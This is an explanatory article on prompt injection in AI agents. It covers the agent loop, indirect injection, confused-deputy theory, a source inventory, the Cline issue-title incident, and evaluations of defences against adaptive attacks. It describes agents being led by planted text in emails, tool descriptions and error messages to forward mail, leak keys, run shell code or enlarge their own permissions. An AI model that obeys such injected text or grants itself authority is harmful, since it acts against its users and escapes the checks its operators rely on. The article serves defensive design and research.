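# Prompt injection and unauthorised authority in AI agents: why a planner must not grant its own permissions

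## How text an AI agent reads can become an action

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that generates text by continuing the text it receives. The attacker places instructions in something the model will process, and the model follows them as if they came from the person it works for. In a chatbot, this usually causes a bad answer. An AI agent is a language model that chooses actions and carries them out with tools over several steps, so the same attack can send an email, delete a database row or make a bank transfer. For that reason, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) call injection in agents "an authorization problem, not a content problem" in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*.

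An agent's planner is the model, or the part of the system built on it, that proposes the next action. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that runs its loop and carries out its requests. The planner produces only text, some of which the harness turns into operations on real files, accounts and networks.

### One turn of the agent loop

A mail assistant might have one tool for reading messages, one for searching the address book and one for sending mail. If its user asks for a summary of the morning's inbox, it needs only the reading tool.

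The harness first assembles the context, which is everything the model will receive. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this step for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The context is a list of items: descriptions of the available tools, the operator's instructions, facts about the environment, and the user's message. Each message has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest priority to lowest) that indicates how much weight its content should have. The server converts the whole list into tokens, integers that stand for words or pieces of words, and the model generates more tokens from them. These decode to either a final answer or a tool call, a request for a named operation with given arguments. The mail assistant's first output is a call to the reading tool.

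So far, nothing has happened outside the model. Willison explains in *How coding agents work* that the harness extracts the request from the model's text, probably with a simple pattern match, and runs the function itself. The harness then adds the result to the context and queries the model again. Because the model keeps no memory between queries, the harness resends the entire conversation each time, which now includes the full text of every email that arrived this morning. The cycle repeats until the model answers without a tool call. Bolin notes that a single turn can include hundreds of calls.

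Suppose one of those emails contains a paragraph asking the assistant to forward certain messages to an outside address. The paragraph sits in the same context as the operator's instructions and the user's request. The model's next output might be the summary, or it might be a call to the sending tool, which the harness would parse and execute exactly as it would a call the user wanted. The attacker only had to send an email, without stealing a password or running code on the user's machine.

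### Direct and indirect injection

Willison (2022) proposed the term "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, after another user showed that a model prompted to translate text would stop translating when the text contained a competing instruction. Willison (2025) credited the term to someone who had used it in May 2022, four months before Willison did.

In those first examples, the attacker was the user, who typed the instructions in their own turn. This is called direct prompt injection. It can expose an operator's hidden prompt or make a public bot embarrass its owner, but the attacker is working through their own session. In indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user places the instructions in content that the agent reads while doing the user's task. The attacker may have no account on the system, and the agent acts with the user's access.

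Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They built mock applications on GPT-4 with tools for search, web pages, email, an address book and a simple memory, and also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant. Instructions planted in retrieved content steered both the mock applications and Bing Chat. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a known rule-breaking prompt, but complied when the same kind of prompt was in a page it was reading. In the mock mail client, an incoming message made the assistant forward the injection to the user's contacts. In another test, the assistant saved part of the injection to its memory, and the behaviour returned in a new session when the user asked it to check its notes. Often the attacker only had to state a goal, and the model worked out the steps.

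These demonstrations used mock tools that returned prepared content, and they do not give a success rate. An attack on code completion worked in small examples but was much less effective inside larger programs. Newer models also ignore most crude injections. The threat model from the 2023 work still applies. Untrusted content is any text the agent reads that someone other than its user or operator could have written or changed. For a mail assistant, that includes nearly everything it is meant to read.

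### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

Programmers faced a similar problem with SQL, the standard language for querying databases. For years, many websites built queries by joining a fixed command to whatever the visitor had typed, so a visitor who typed fragments of SQL could change the command. Parameterised queries prevent this by fixing the structure of the query before any user input is added. The application writes the command with placeholders for the values, and the database then binds the visitor's text to a placeholder and treats it as a value, whatever it contains.

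Narisetty and colleagues group SQL injection with two related attacks, buffer overflows (where an attacker's data spills into the memory that controls a program) and cross-site scripting (where user input ends up as active code in a web page). Engineers contained all three by changing the system's structure, for instance by making data memory non-executable, rather than by getting better at recognising malicious input.

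In 2022, Willison hoped for a fix like the one for SQL injection, an interface with separate parameters for instructions and data. In April 2023 he added that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture of language models. One reason, given in a reply he quoted in Willison (2022), *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, is that the SQL fix corrects a mistake in syntax, and a prompt has no formal syntax. A database parser can tell a command from a value, but a language model processes a sequence of tokens and has a learned tendency to follow instructions wherever they appear.

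Every message in the context carries a role marker, but these markers are themselves tokens in the sequence, and the model has only learned to give them weight. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how far that learning goes. They trained classifiers to detect from a model's internal activations which role marker enclosed a passage. The training passages were identical under every marker, so the classifiers could not rely on wording. The researchers then wrapped an entire short conversation about gardening, including the model's own reasoning, in user markers. The classifiers still gave the reasoning passages an 85% probability of being the model's reasoning and only 2% of being user text, because the style of the passages outweighed their label. This case study used one small open model, but the team found the same pattern in others.

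Perhaps the closest equivalent to the escaping that protects a database is to change how the server converts forged role markers in tool output to tokens. The server can encode them as ordinary word fragments instead of the special tokens used for genuine markers. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, tested this on four families of open-weight models. On three of them, it lowered the attack's success rate by 39 to 66 percentage points. On one model, Qwen3-8B, the rate fell by only 8 points, because the model still treated the forged text as a genuine turn based on its wording. An attacker who searched for substitute markers found them on three of the four families. The measure is useful, but it is less reliable than a parameterised query. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise describes delimiters,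 role labels and written warnings as useful practices that do not create a hard security boundary.

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. He considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it leads developers to expect a complete fix. In his example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. He writes that the model has no separate categories for data and instructions, and that "there is only ever 'next token'". He thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, so he recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and using deterministic software to limit its actions.

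The forecast is a hedged judgement about current models, and a new architecture could prove it wrong. Someone building an agent today does not need it to be right, because no available model comes with the guarantee that a parameterised query gives.

### The confused deputy

David C's phrase adapts an older one from operating systems. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler was stored in a directory called SYSX. It also wrote usage statistics to a file there, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file in that directory, which included the billing records. One day a customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler had the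 necessary permission, the operating system let it open the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Every check had passed, and the obvious repairs Hardy goes through all fail. The compiler could refuse file names in SYSX, but some users had good reason to write there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the staff added a permission elsewhere. An agent's developers do much the same when they connect a sending tool to an assistant that previously only read mail.

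Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, its invoker and its own permission over SYSX. The compiler had no way to specify which authority it was using for a particular write.

Permission and authority differ in this story. A permission is a recorded rule that a principal (a person, organisation or agent whose permissions someone can state and check) may perform a given operation on a given object. Authority is everything a principal can bring about with its permissions, directly or through others. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro give the example of Alice, who may read a file, and Bob, who may not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file although no record grants him permission. What Bob can do therefore depends on how Alice behaves as well as on the recorded permissions. Miller and Shapiro complain that security analysis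 usually ignores behaviour and assumes that every program is hostile, which is safe but too pessimistic for programs whose code an analyst can inspect. That assumption seems about right for a planner that has just read a stranger's email.

The compiler's permission over SYSX was also an example of ambient authority, which needs no separate grant for each resource the program names. Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished*, define it as authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user", and compare it to a door that opens by itself for anyone allowed through. For example, a program opening a file on Unix supplies the file's name but presents no credential.

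The alternative is a capability, an unforgeable grant of one kind of operation on a stated set of objects. It both identifies the object and carries the right to use it. Under Hardy's solution, the compiler holds a capability for the statistics file, and the customer supplies another for the debugging output. A customer with no right to the billing file has no capability for it to supply, so they cannot start the attack. Miller and Shapiro find both styles in Unix. The copy command receives two file names, so it needs access to every file its user might name, whereas a command that receives two files already open needs no other access.

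Rajani, Garg and Rezk prove in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that access control and capability systems are fundamentally different, even though a table of who may do what holds the same entries whichever way one reads it.

An ordinary mail assistant has ambient authority, because one login lets it read every message in the mailbox and send to any recipient. An assistant built on capabilities would receive, for this task, a grant to read this morning's messages and no grant to send, which would prevent the attack described earlier. This would not protect an assistant that needs to read and send in the same task. Miller and colleagues warn that a deputy must also keep each authority tied to its purpose, which Hardy's compiler could do in fixed code. A planner can connect a grant with its purpose only by using the text in its context, and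 the attacker may have written some of that text, so the harness has to keep the connection instead.

### Borrowed and enlarged authority

Injected text can cause an agent to misuse permissions it already has. For example, if a mail assistant has permission to send email, an attacker's email can induce it to forward private messages without any change to the permission records. This is like Alice passing copies to Bob, but without Alice intending it.

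Injected text can also get the agent to give itself a permission it did not have when it read the text. The agent might edit the permission store, where the harness keeps the permissions it checks (often a settings file), or approve its own request for wider access. Either way, the recorded permissions change, and the new permission remains even after someone deletes the malicious email.

An attacker who borrows one of an agent's permissions can use it to gain others. Suppose the harness checks outgoing mail against a file of approved recipients, and one of the assistant's tools can edit that file. An attacker who borrows the editing permission once can add an outside address, and every later message to that address will pass the check.

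Borrowing and enlargement need different remedies. To prevent borrowing, a designer can reduce the authority the agent holds while it handles untrusted content, or stop that content from choosing actions and their arguments. To prevent enlargement, the designer needs a permission store and a check that no tool call can alter. Codex shows why the check has to run outside the model's context. Its harness inserts a message that describes to the model which folders it may write to and when it must ask the user. However, the limits are enforced by a sandbox, a restricted environment in which Codex's own command-line tool runs, so text that misleads the model about the limits does not change them. Bolin adds that the sandbox covers only that tool, and that tools users connect from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

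## Listing what the agent reads and who can change it

To work out which of the agent's permissions an attacker could use, a designer must first identify whose text reaches the planner. A threat model, which states what the attacker can and cannot do, lets the designer do this one source at a time.

### What the attacker controls

Defenders should assume that the attacker controls at least one channel of content the agent reads and knows how the agent works. Attackers often do know this. For example, the Cline project, which makes an open-source coding agent, kept the prompt and tool list of its issue-sorting agent in a public repository.

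The attacker cannot change the harness, the permission store or the model's weights. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) similarly assumes that text injected into a coding agent can steer the tool calls the model proposes but cannot modify the harness or the permissions stored there. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) also leaves out most tampering with weights, training and hardware. It treats the model as unreliable at deciding what is authorised, though not necessarily malicious, so the model's output is only a request for the system to check.

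The designer has to make these limits true, for instance by stopping the agent from editing its own settings file.

The work then goes in this order:

1. List every source of text that can enter the context, including text that few people think of as a document, such as tool descriptions, error messages and file names.
2. For each source, name everyone who can write to it, directly or through a program that copies text into it.
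3. Record whether the harness loads the source automatically or only when the agent looks for it.
4. Record which tools the planner can call once the text is in the context. Because the harness resends the whole conversation each time, this normally means every tool available for the rest of the session.
5. Follow what the agent writes, and add any file, note or cache that a later session or another program will read.

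For each source, suppose that its least trustworthy writer is the attacker.

### Material from outside

An attacker can edit material that the agent already relies on or supply material that it will retrieve, such as a web page or an email. Supplying material requires no access to the user's systems.

Researchers can measure prompt injection most easily on the public web. For Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026), a team searched Common Crawl, a public archive with monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages, for known injection phrases. Most matches were harmless, many of them in articles about prompt injection, so the team used Google's Gemini model to classify the intent of each match and then reviewed the results by hand. They found pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to make assistants promote a business, and instructions meant to drive AI agents away. A smaller number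 of pages tried to steal data or delete files, and most of these looked like crude experiments by individual site authors.

Repeated scans showed a 32% rise in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't say how many pages this involved, so the rise could amount to only a few. The search also relied on familiar phrasings, and the archive omits most social media.

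*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports a search of 1.2 billion addresses, about half of the October 2025 archive. The search confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Site operators placed 81% of the injections, contributors such as people posting job adverts on someone else's site placed 18%, and commenters placed 2%. An agent that reads only approved domains can therefore still read text by strangers. In a larger set that included two other sources, about 70% of the injections were in parts of the page that a browser does not display, so a person looking at the page would miss them.

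The team also tested how often 13 models complied with injections while summarising pages. Compliance was highest, at 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. It fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure.

Those rates are for text that site authors mostly write for any machine that reads the page. An attacker who chooses a particular agent and knows its task can succeed much more often. *CARI* (Fu, Wu et al., 2026) studies coding agents that depend on a component another team runs, such as a backend service or a test system. That team may legitimately report that its service has failed and why, but it has no authority over the developer's files or credentials. An agent trying to fix the failure may still do whatever the error message recommends. Ten attacks that put malicious instructions in these messages succeeded in 94.8% of 3,000 trials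 across five models. Success rates were 61.3% on Codex and 58.7% on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Fu and colleagues then kept the malicious text identical and changed only where the agent encountered it. GPT-5.4-mini carried out the attack in 8.9% of trials when the text was in a static debugging file, 35.6% when it was in a log, and 93.3% when it came back as an error after the agent's own action. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 2.2%, 57.8% and 97.8%. The researchers built the application for the experiment and neither model is current, so the exact rates may differ in other applications and newer models. Still, the differences are large enough that an inventory should list the results of the agent's own calls separately from the files it reads.

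### Material the agent already relies on

An attacker needs some access to edit material the agent relies on, but often not much. Many coding agents read a project instruction file that describes how to build and test the code. According to Anthropic, Claude Code reads these files from the working directory and the directories above it when a session starts. The harness delivers them as a user message immediately after the system prompt. Teams share these files through version control, so a contributor whose change gets merged can place text in a position the model has learned to associate with the user. In the experiment by Bouras and colleagues, attacks succeeded most often through this kind of file.

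Like the message that tells Codex its limits, these files are only context for the model and enforce nothing, as Anthropic notes.

Claude Code also keeps notes that the model writes for itself, and loads them at the start of every conversation. An attacker doesn't need direct access to such a memory if the agent will save injected text to it, as the mock assistant built by Greshake and colleagues did. Surapani and colleagues describe the error as promoting untrusted text to trusted internal state. They cite work by Patlan and colleagues in which agents could be more vulnerable to planted memories than to direct injection, because the models treated an old entry as established context. Surapani and colleagues propose labelling each stored item with its source, and keeping text with an untrusted label away from sensitive operations unless an authorisation check allows it.

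Tool descriptions are easier to overlook because they look like part of the software. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tools on separate servers, which may belong to other companies. Each server describes its tools, and the model reads these descriptions to decide when and how to call each tool. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers connected Cursor, a coding agent, to a server whose description of an addition tool contained hidden instructions. The agent read the user's private keys and passed them to the server as an extra argument. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog did not show the keys.

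In a second test, the malicious server's description included a false rule about an email tool on a trusted server. The agent then sent the user's emails to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient. This attack works even if the agent never calls the malicious server's own tool. A server can also change a description after the user has approved it.

Invariant Labs sells security products for agents, and its demonstrations do not include success rates. Its main point does not depend on them, because the user approves a short summary while the model reads the full text. Invariant Labs recommends showing users the whole description, restricting data flow between servers, and pinning each description. To pin a description, the harness stores its hash, a short fingerprint that changes when the text changes, and checks the hash before using the description.

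Pinning cannot help if the description was malicious when the user approved it. Surapani and colleagues add that a tool's code can change while its description stays the same. They recommend verifying what the tool can do, recording its version and origin along with the hash, and reviewing its permissions after any change.

### A worked inventory

Consider a coding agent on a developer's laptop. It can read and edit files, run commands, fetch web pages and use a public issue tracker through an MCP server. Its inventory might look like this:

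| Source | Who can write to it | Loads automatically? | Tools live when the agent reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's request | The developer, and the author of anything they paste | Yes | All |
| Main project instruction file | Contributors, and the agent itself | Yes, at session start | All, for the whole session |
| Instruction file in a subfolder | Contributors, and the agent itself | When the agent reads files in that folder | All, from then on |
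| Saved memory | The agent, under the influence of anything it has read | Yes, at session start | All, in every later session |
| Tool descriptions | Whoever runs each server | Yes, when the server is connected | All, including other servers' tools |
| Source code, comments and file names | Contributors and authors of dependencies | File names perhaps, contents on request | All, from then on |
| Test and command output | Authors of the code that runs, and of any data it prints | With the result of each call | All, from then on |
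| Errors from another team's service | That team, or an attacker who controls the service | With the result of each call | All, from then on |
| Issues and comments | Anyone with an account on the tracker | No | All, from then on |
| Web pages | Site owners, contributors and commenters | No | All, from then on |

An ordinary harness offers the agent all its tools for the whole session, so text from any source can prompt the agent to use any of them. A stranger's comment on an issue can lead to a shell command as easily as the developer's request can. The designer can now look for combinations of source and tool to remove. For example, an agent that sorts issues may not need a shell.

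Pasted text is easy to misclassify. Bouras and colleagues count the user's request as trusted, which is reasonable for words the user typed. But a developer who pastes an error log or a customer's email into the request did not write it and may not have read it closely. A harness that trusts the whole request would treat a stranger's words as the user's. It can avoid some of these errors by accepting pasted material as a separate attachment with its own source label.

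A similar mistake is to trust a document because it is stored internally. A ticket database may be visible only to staff, but if a public support form creates the tickets, any customer can write to it. The inventory has to record who can write to each source, because read access is a poor guide to write access.

### Two graphs, one for authority and one for content

The inventory records where text comes from, but the harness must also track whose authority a tool call would use. Surapani and colleagues separate the two by drawing two graphs.

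The delegation graph shows who holds authority and who passed it to whom. It runs from the user through the organisation operating the agent to the main agent, then to any sub-agents and finally to tool endpoints, which are the services and files that tool calls act on. Authority should shrink at each step. The provenance graph traces instructions, retrieved documents, memory entries and tool outputs from their sources to the operations they might influence.

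A tool endpoint such as a mailbox belongs in both graphs. It is in the delegation graph because the user has allowed the assistant to read it, and in the provenance graph because it contains text from strangers. Permission to read the mailbox does not give the people who write to it permission to direct the assistant.

At each tool call, the harness can tell from the delegation graph which permissions the call could use, but it has to judge from the provenance graph whether the call may use them, given the text that prompted it. That judgement is harder because the planner combines everything in its context and keeps no reliable record of which passage led to a call. Surapani and colleagues offer their notation as a shared vocabulary, without a formal semantics that would settle such cases.

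### How an issue title could reach Cline's releases

Cline's developers use GitHub, a code-hosting service that can run automated jobs called workflows. A workflow that includes an agent may build the agent's prompt from the maintainers' instructions and from issues, comments or logs. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) explains that the agent may also inherit the workflow's access tokens and other credentials.

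Cline added such a workflow on 21 December 2025, using Claude to sort incoming issues. Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), reports that any GitHub user could start the workflow by opening an issue, and that the agent could run shell commands. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who discovered the flaw, explains in *Clinejection* (published as adnanthekhan) that the workflow copied the issue's title directly into the prompt, so a stranger's text became part of the operator's instructions. In his tests on a copy of the repository, Claude ran his planted code every time.

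The workflow's recorded permissions were narrow. It could read the repository and write to issues, but could not change Cline's code. However, it shared a cache, a store of files that jobs reuse to save time, with the workflow that published Cline's nightly test releases. Someone running code in the issue-sorting job could plant files in the cache, and the release workflow would load them while it held the publishing credentials. Those credentials could publish production releases too, because the extension marketplaces tie a token to a publisher and Cline used the same npm package for both kinds of release. (npm is a public registry of JavaScript packages.)

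The delegation graph shows that no one had given the issue-sorting agent authority to publish, but the provenance graph contains a path from the issue title to the prompt, then through the shell and the cache to the release workflow. A list of the agent's inputs would have missed this path because the agent never needed to read the cache. A designer would have found it only by tracing what the agent could write to.

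Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and tried several times to reach the company before publishing his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. On 17 February, someone used that token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. The only change was an install script that added OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program. Cline published a corrected version about eight hours later. Rizwan reports that the company found no unauthorised releases of its editor extensions.

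It remains uncertain who published the February release and how they gained access. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the cache between 31 January and 3 February. He considers the issue-sorting workflow the most obvious way in, but says it is unclear whether the intruder used it. His tests show that an issue title could make the agent run code, but a connection between this weakness and the February release is likely but unproven. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* also describes the exploitation only as reported.

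Rizwan writes that giving a model a shell in this setting is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". Cline has said any future automation of this kind will be read-only and have no shell. It also stopped using caches in workflows that handle publishing credentials, which would protect a release even if another job ran an attacker's code. It replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a system that links each release to a specific workflow run, and it now checks that revoked credentials have stopped working. Khan recommended publishing nightly builds under a separate identity and package name, so that a stolen nightly credential could not publish a production release.

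## Why the planner cannot decide what it is allowed to do

After the intrusion, Cline ruled out giving a shell to any future agent of this kind. Many developers would rather keep the tools and use a model that ignores instructions from strangers, but no current model does this reliably. Defences inside the model make injection rarer, yet attackers who keep revising their text still get through, and the text alone does not show whether its author had the authority to make the request. The planner therefore cannot safely manage its own permissions, even though it has the information about the task needed to judge when wider access is necessary.

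### How model-level defences work

*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) describes three defences that change what the model learns. Training on an instruction hierarchy teaches a model to prioritise instructions from higher-privilege roles, so the operator's rules should outweigh a sentence in a retrieved web page. StruQ places instructions and data in separate channels and fine-tunes the model to follow only the instruction channel. SecAlign trains the model to prefer responses that carry out the authorised task over responses that obey an injection.

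Other defences change the model's input rather than the model itself. Spotlighting marks or transforms untrusted passages so that the model can distinguish them from instructions. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, in case the model has stopped following it.

A third approach adds a classifier, usually a smaller model, that screens text entering or leaving the main model. MELON is a more elaborate detector that runs the agent twice. In the second run, it replaces the user's request with a harmless request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool calls in both runs, they probably came from the retrieved text and not from the user.

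Even when screening works, it can prevent an agent from finishing the user's task. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a test in which a classifier called PromptGuard discarded every email or document it flagged, along with the data the agent needed. Under one attack, the agent finished the user's real task only 16.19% of the time.

Training a model on an instruction hierarchy can also leave large gaps. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests of GPT-4o-mini, which was trained this way. In those tests, existing attacks that were not tailored to the defence succeeded 68% of the time on one benchmark and 75% on another.

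### Attacks designed against the defence

Many of these defences looked strong when first published because their designers had tested them on fixed lists of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve of them with adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs against a known defence and revises until they work. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

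The automated attacks ran in a loop in which a program generated candidate injections, submitted them to the defended system, scored the responses and used the scores to produce better candidates. In the reinforcement-learning version, a language model wrote the candidates and the program updated that model's weights after each round. In the search version, a model rewrote the most promising candidates. A gradient version used the target model's internals to estimate which changes would help, but the team found this method unreliable. More than 500 people also tried to break the defences by hand in an online competition.

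Two of the twelve defences mainly target jailbreaks, in which the user is the one trying to get forbidden output. The table shows the automated results for the other ten.

| Defence | Method | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | Over 95% success |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Trains on separate channels | Success in every case tested |
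| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to prefer the authorised task | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifiers | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret test task | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Compares two runs | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

On a fixed set of attacks, success rates had been as low as 1% for spotlighting and sandwiching, and 2% for MetaSecAlign.

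Sandwiching reminds the model of the user's task, but one effective strategy in the attacks was to present the attacker's action as a necessary step in that task. Even a model that pursued only the user's task could then comply. Many texts that passed the classifiers looked like ordinary office notes about company procedure, and a classifier strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of genuine mail.

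Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous conditions, with no tight limit on computing power and, for the attack on the classifiers, each classifier's confidence score as feedback. They also tested different defences on different benchmarks, so the percentages cannot be used to rank the defences. The people in the competition had only limited information and feedback, but they still broke every defence they faced. On a selected subset of cases, the search attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded in every case.

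A developer can add successful attacks to the training data, but this helps only if the attacks are varied enough. Help Net Security reports that researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology retrained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on attacks from two automated tools, then tested it on three attacks that were not in its training data. The version trained on 7,132 attacks failed in up to 47.5% of cases, and the version trained on 4,282 failed in up to 27.5%. The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups.

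The researchers think the tools had mostly reworded a few tricks. They rewarded a tool for finding new techniques and trained agents to check each action against the user's request. Off-the-shelf attacks then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who kept rewriting their attacks for about 250 tries still succeeded in up to 10% of the hard cases. There were only 40 of these cases, chosen because simple attacks had already worked in them against the undefended model, so the 10% figure probably overstates the risk in ordinary use.

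### What repeated attempts add up to

An attacker can often try again with little effort, by sending another email or opening another issue, so the success rate of a single attempt is a poor measure of the eventual risk.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 with a chart of attack success rates. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, transcribes the model's results as 4.7% after 1 attempt, 33.6% after 10 and 63.0% after 100. The other four models in the chart did worse, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 92.0% after 100 attempts.

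If the attempts were independent and each had the same chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 0.047, this gives about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured rates are lower, so at least one of those assumptions is wrong.

The simplest explanation is that some test cases are much harder to break than others. Suppose an attack never works in 37% of cases and has a 7.5% chance per attempt in the remaining 63%. The average single-attempt rate is still 4.7%, but the later figures change:

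| Attempts | Reported | Same chance in every case | Two kinds of case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.0% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The first and last rows of the final column match because they determine the two assumed numbers. The middle row is a modest check and comes within half a point. A more gradual spread of difficulty could also fit, as could attacks so similar that a case which resists one tends to resist the others.

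The gap is partly good news, because many cases withstood a hundred attempts. But it also means 4.7% understates the danger in the weaker cases, and an attacker who can recognise those cases will concentrate on them.

The cases that held up did so only against the attacks in this test. According to Anthropic's system card, a developer's report on its tests of a model, the security company Gray Swan took the attacks from a public arena where thousands of people had tried to break leading models, and kept those that had worked on several models. The attacks were strong, but nobody had revised them against Opus 4.5, and Anthropic expects determined attackers with enough time to do better. Gray Swan ran the benchmark on indirect injections alone and again with direct injections and jailbreaks included. The chart's title leaves it unclear which version the three figures describe.

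Narisetty and colleagues attribute the figures to Shade, an adaptive attack tool also made by Gray Swan, but Anthropic reports separate results for Shade. In coding tests against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, Shade succeeded in 0.3% of single attempts and in 10.0% of cases within 200 attempts. Without extended thinking, the rates were 0.7% and 17.5%.

Independence matters less when one piece of text reaches many agents. If 10,000 agents read a page whose injection works 0.2% of the time, the expected number of successes is 20, whether or not the outcomes are independent. The attacker does not need to choose a victim or make a second attempt.

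### Figures from 2026

By mid-2026, Claude models had nearly saturated the older benchmark. TechFeed describes its replacement, which Anthropic developed with Gray Swan and the UK and US government AI testing institutes. It has 28 scenarios covering coding, tool use and graphical interfaces, and 1,130 attacks. Results on the new benchmark are not comparable with those for Opus 4.5.

*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results in which attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on the first attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. The corresponding rates for Opus 4.8 were 0.5% and 5.5%. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 16.5% of the time on Meta's Muse Spark, the most robust model from another developer, and 20.0% on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

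OpenAI's own tests give lower rates for its models. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. OpenAI generated the direct attacks with GPT-Red, an automated attacker it had trained to find weaknesses. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, gives OpenAI's October figures for the newer GPT-6 Sol, which resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, so about one indirect attack in 35 succeeded. For both models, attacks in text that arrived through a tool succeeded far more often than attacks in text typed by the user.

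Gray Swan has since begun publishing its own comparisons. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with an attack success rate of 2.3% within 15 attacks. Anthropic's models were close behind, and its newest entries in the tracker include Claude Opus 5.5. The rate for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, another open-weight model. An operator who switches to a cheaper model could therefore lose most of this protection without changing the agent's tools or permissions.

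Attack success also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a constrained coding environment. In a graphical interface, attacks succeeded in 17.8% of single attempts. Within 200 attempts, they succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with added safeguards. Both 200-attempt figures are multiples of one-fourteenth, so the test may have had as few as 14 scenarios. For a later model, Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports that attacks succeeded in 7.03% of single coding attempts, or 2.09% with safeguards. The higher rate could reflect a stronger attacker or harder scenarios, so it does not show that the later model was weaker.

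The best published result comes from browser use. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 scenarios. If the scenarios were a random sample, no successful attacks in 129 would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. The scenarios also came from a test set, and a real attacker can try attacks outside it.

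### The same text from two authors

A future model might bring all these rates close to zero, but it would still lack information it needs to decide what it may do.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, prove this with a short argument. They divide information into two kinds. Model-level information includes the text the model receives and anything it computes from that text, such as a judgement that a passage looks suspicious. System-level information stays outside the model and includes the recorded author of each document and each person's permissions.

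Suppose an agent maintains the mailing list for a company's confidential reports, and its user asks it to deal with the notes in a shared document. One note is a request to add a new address. In one case, the note was written by the finance director, who has permission to change the list. In another, exactly the same words were written by a contractor who is allowed to edit the document but not the list. The user's request and the rest of the context are the same in both cases.

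A deterministic rule that depends only on the text and the user's request must give the same answer in both cases. If it allows the change, it lets the contractor act without permission. If it refuses, it blocks the finance director. More training cannot help, because the two inputs are identical.

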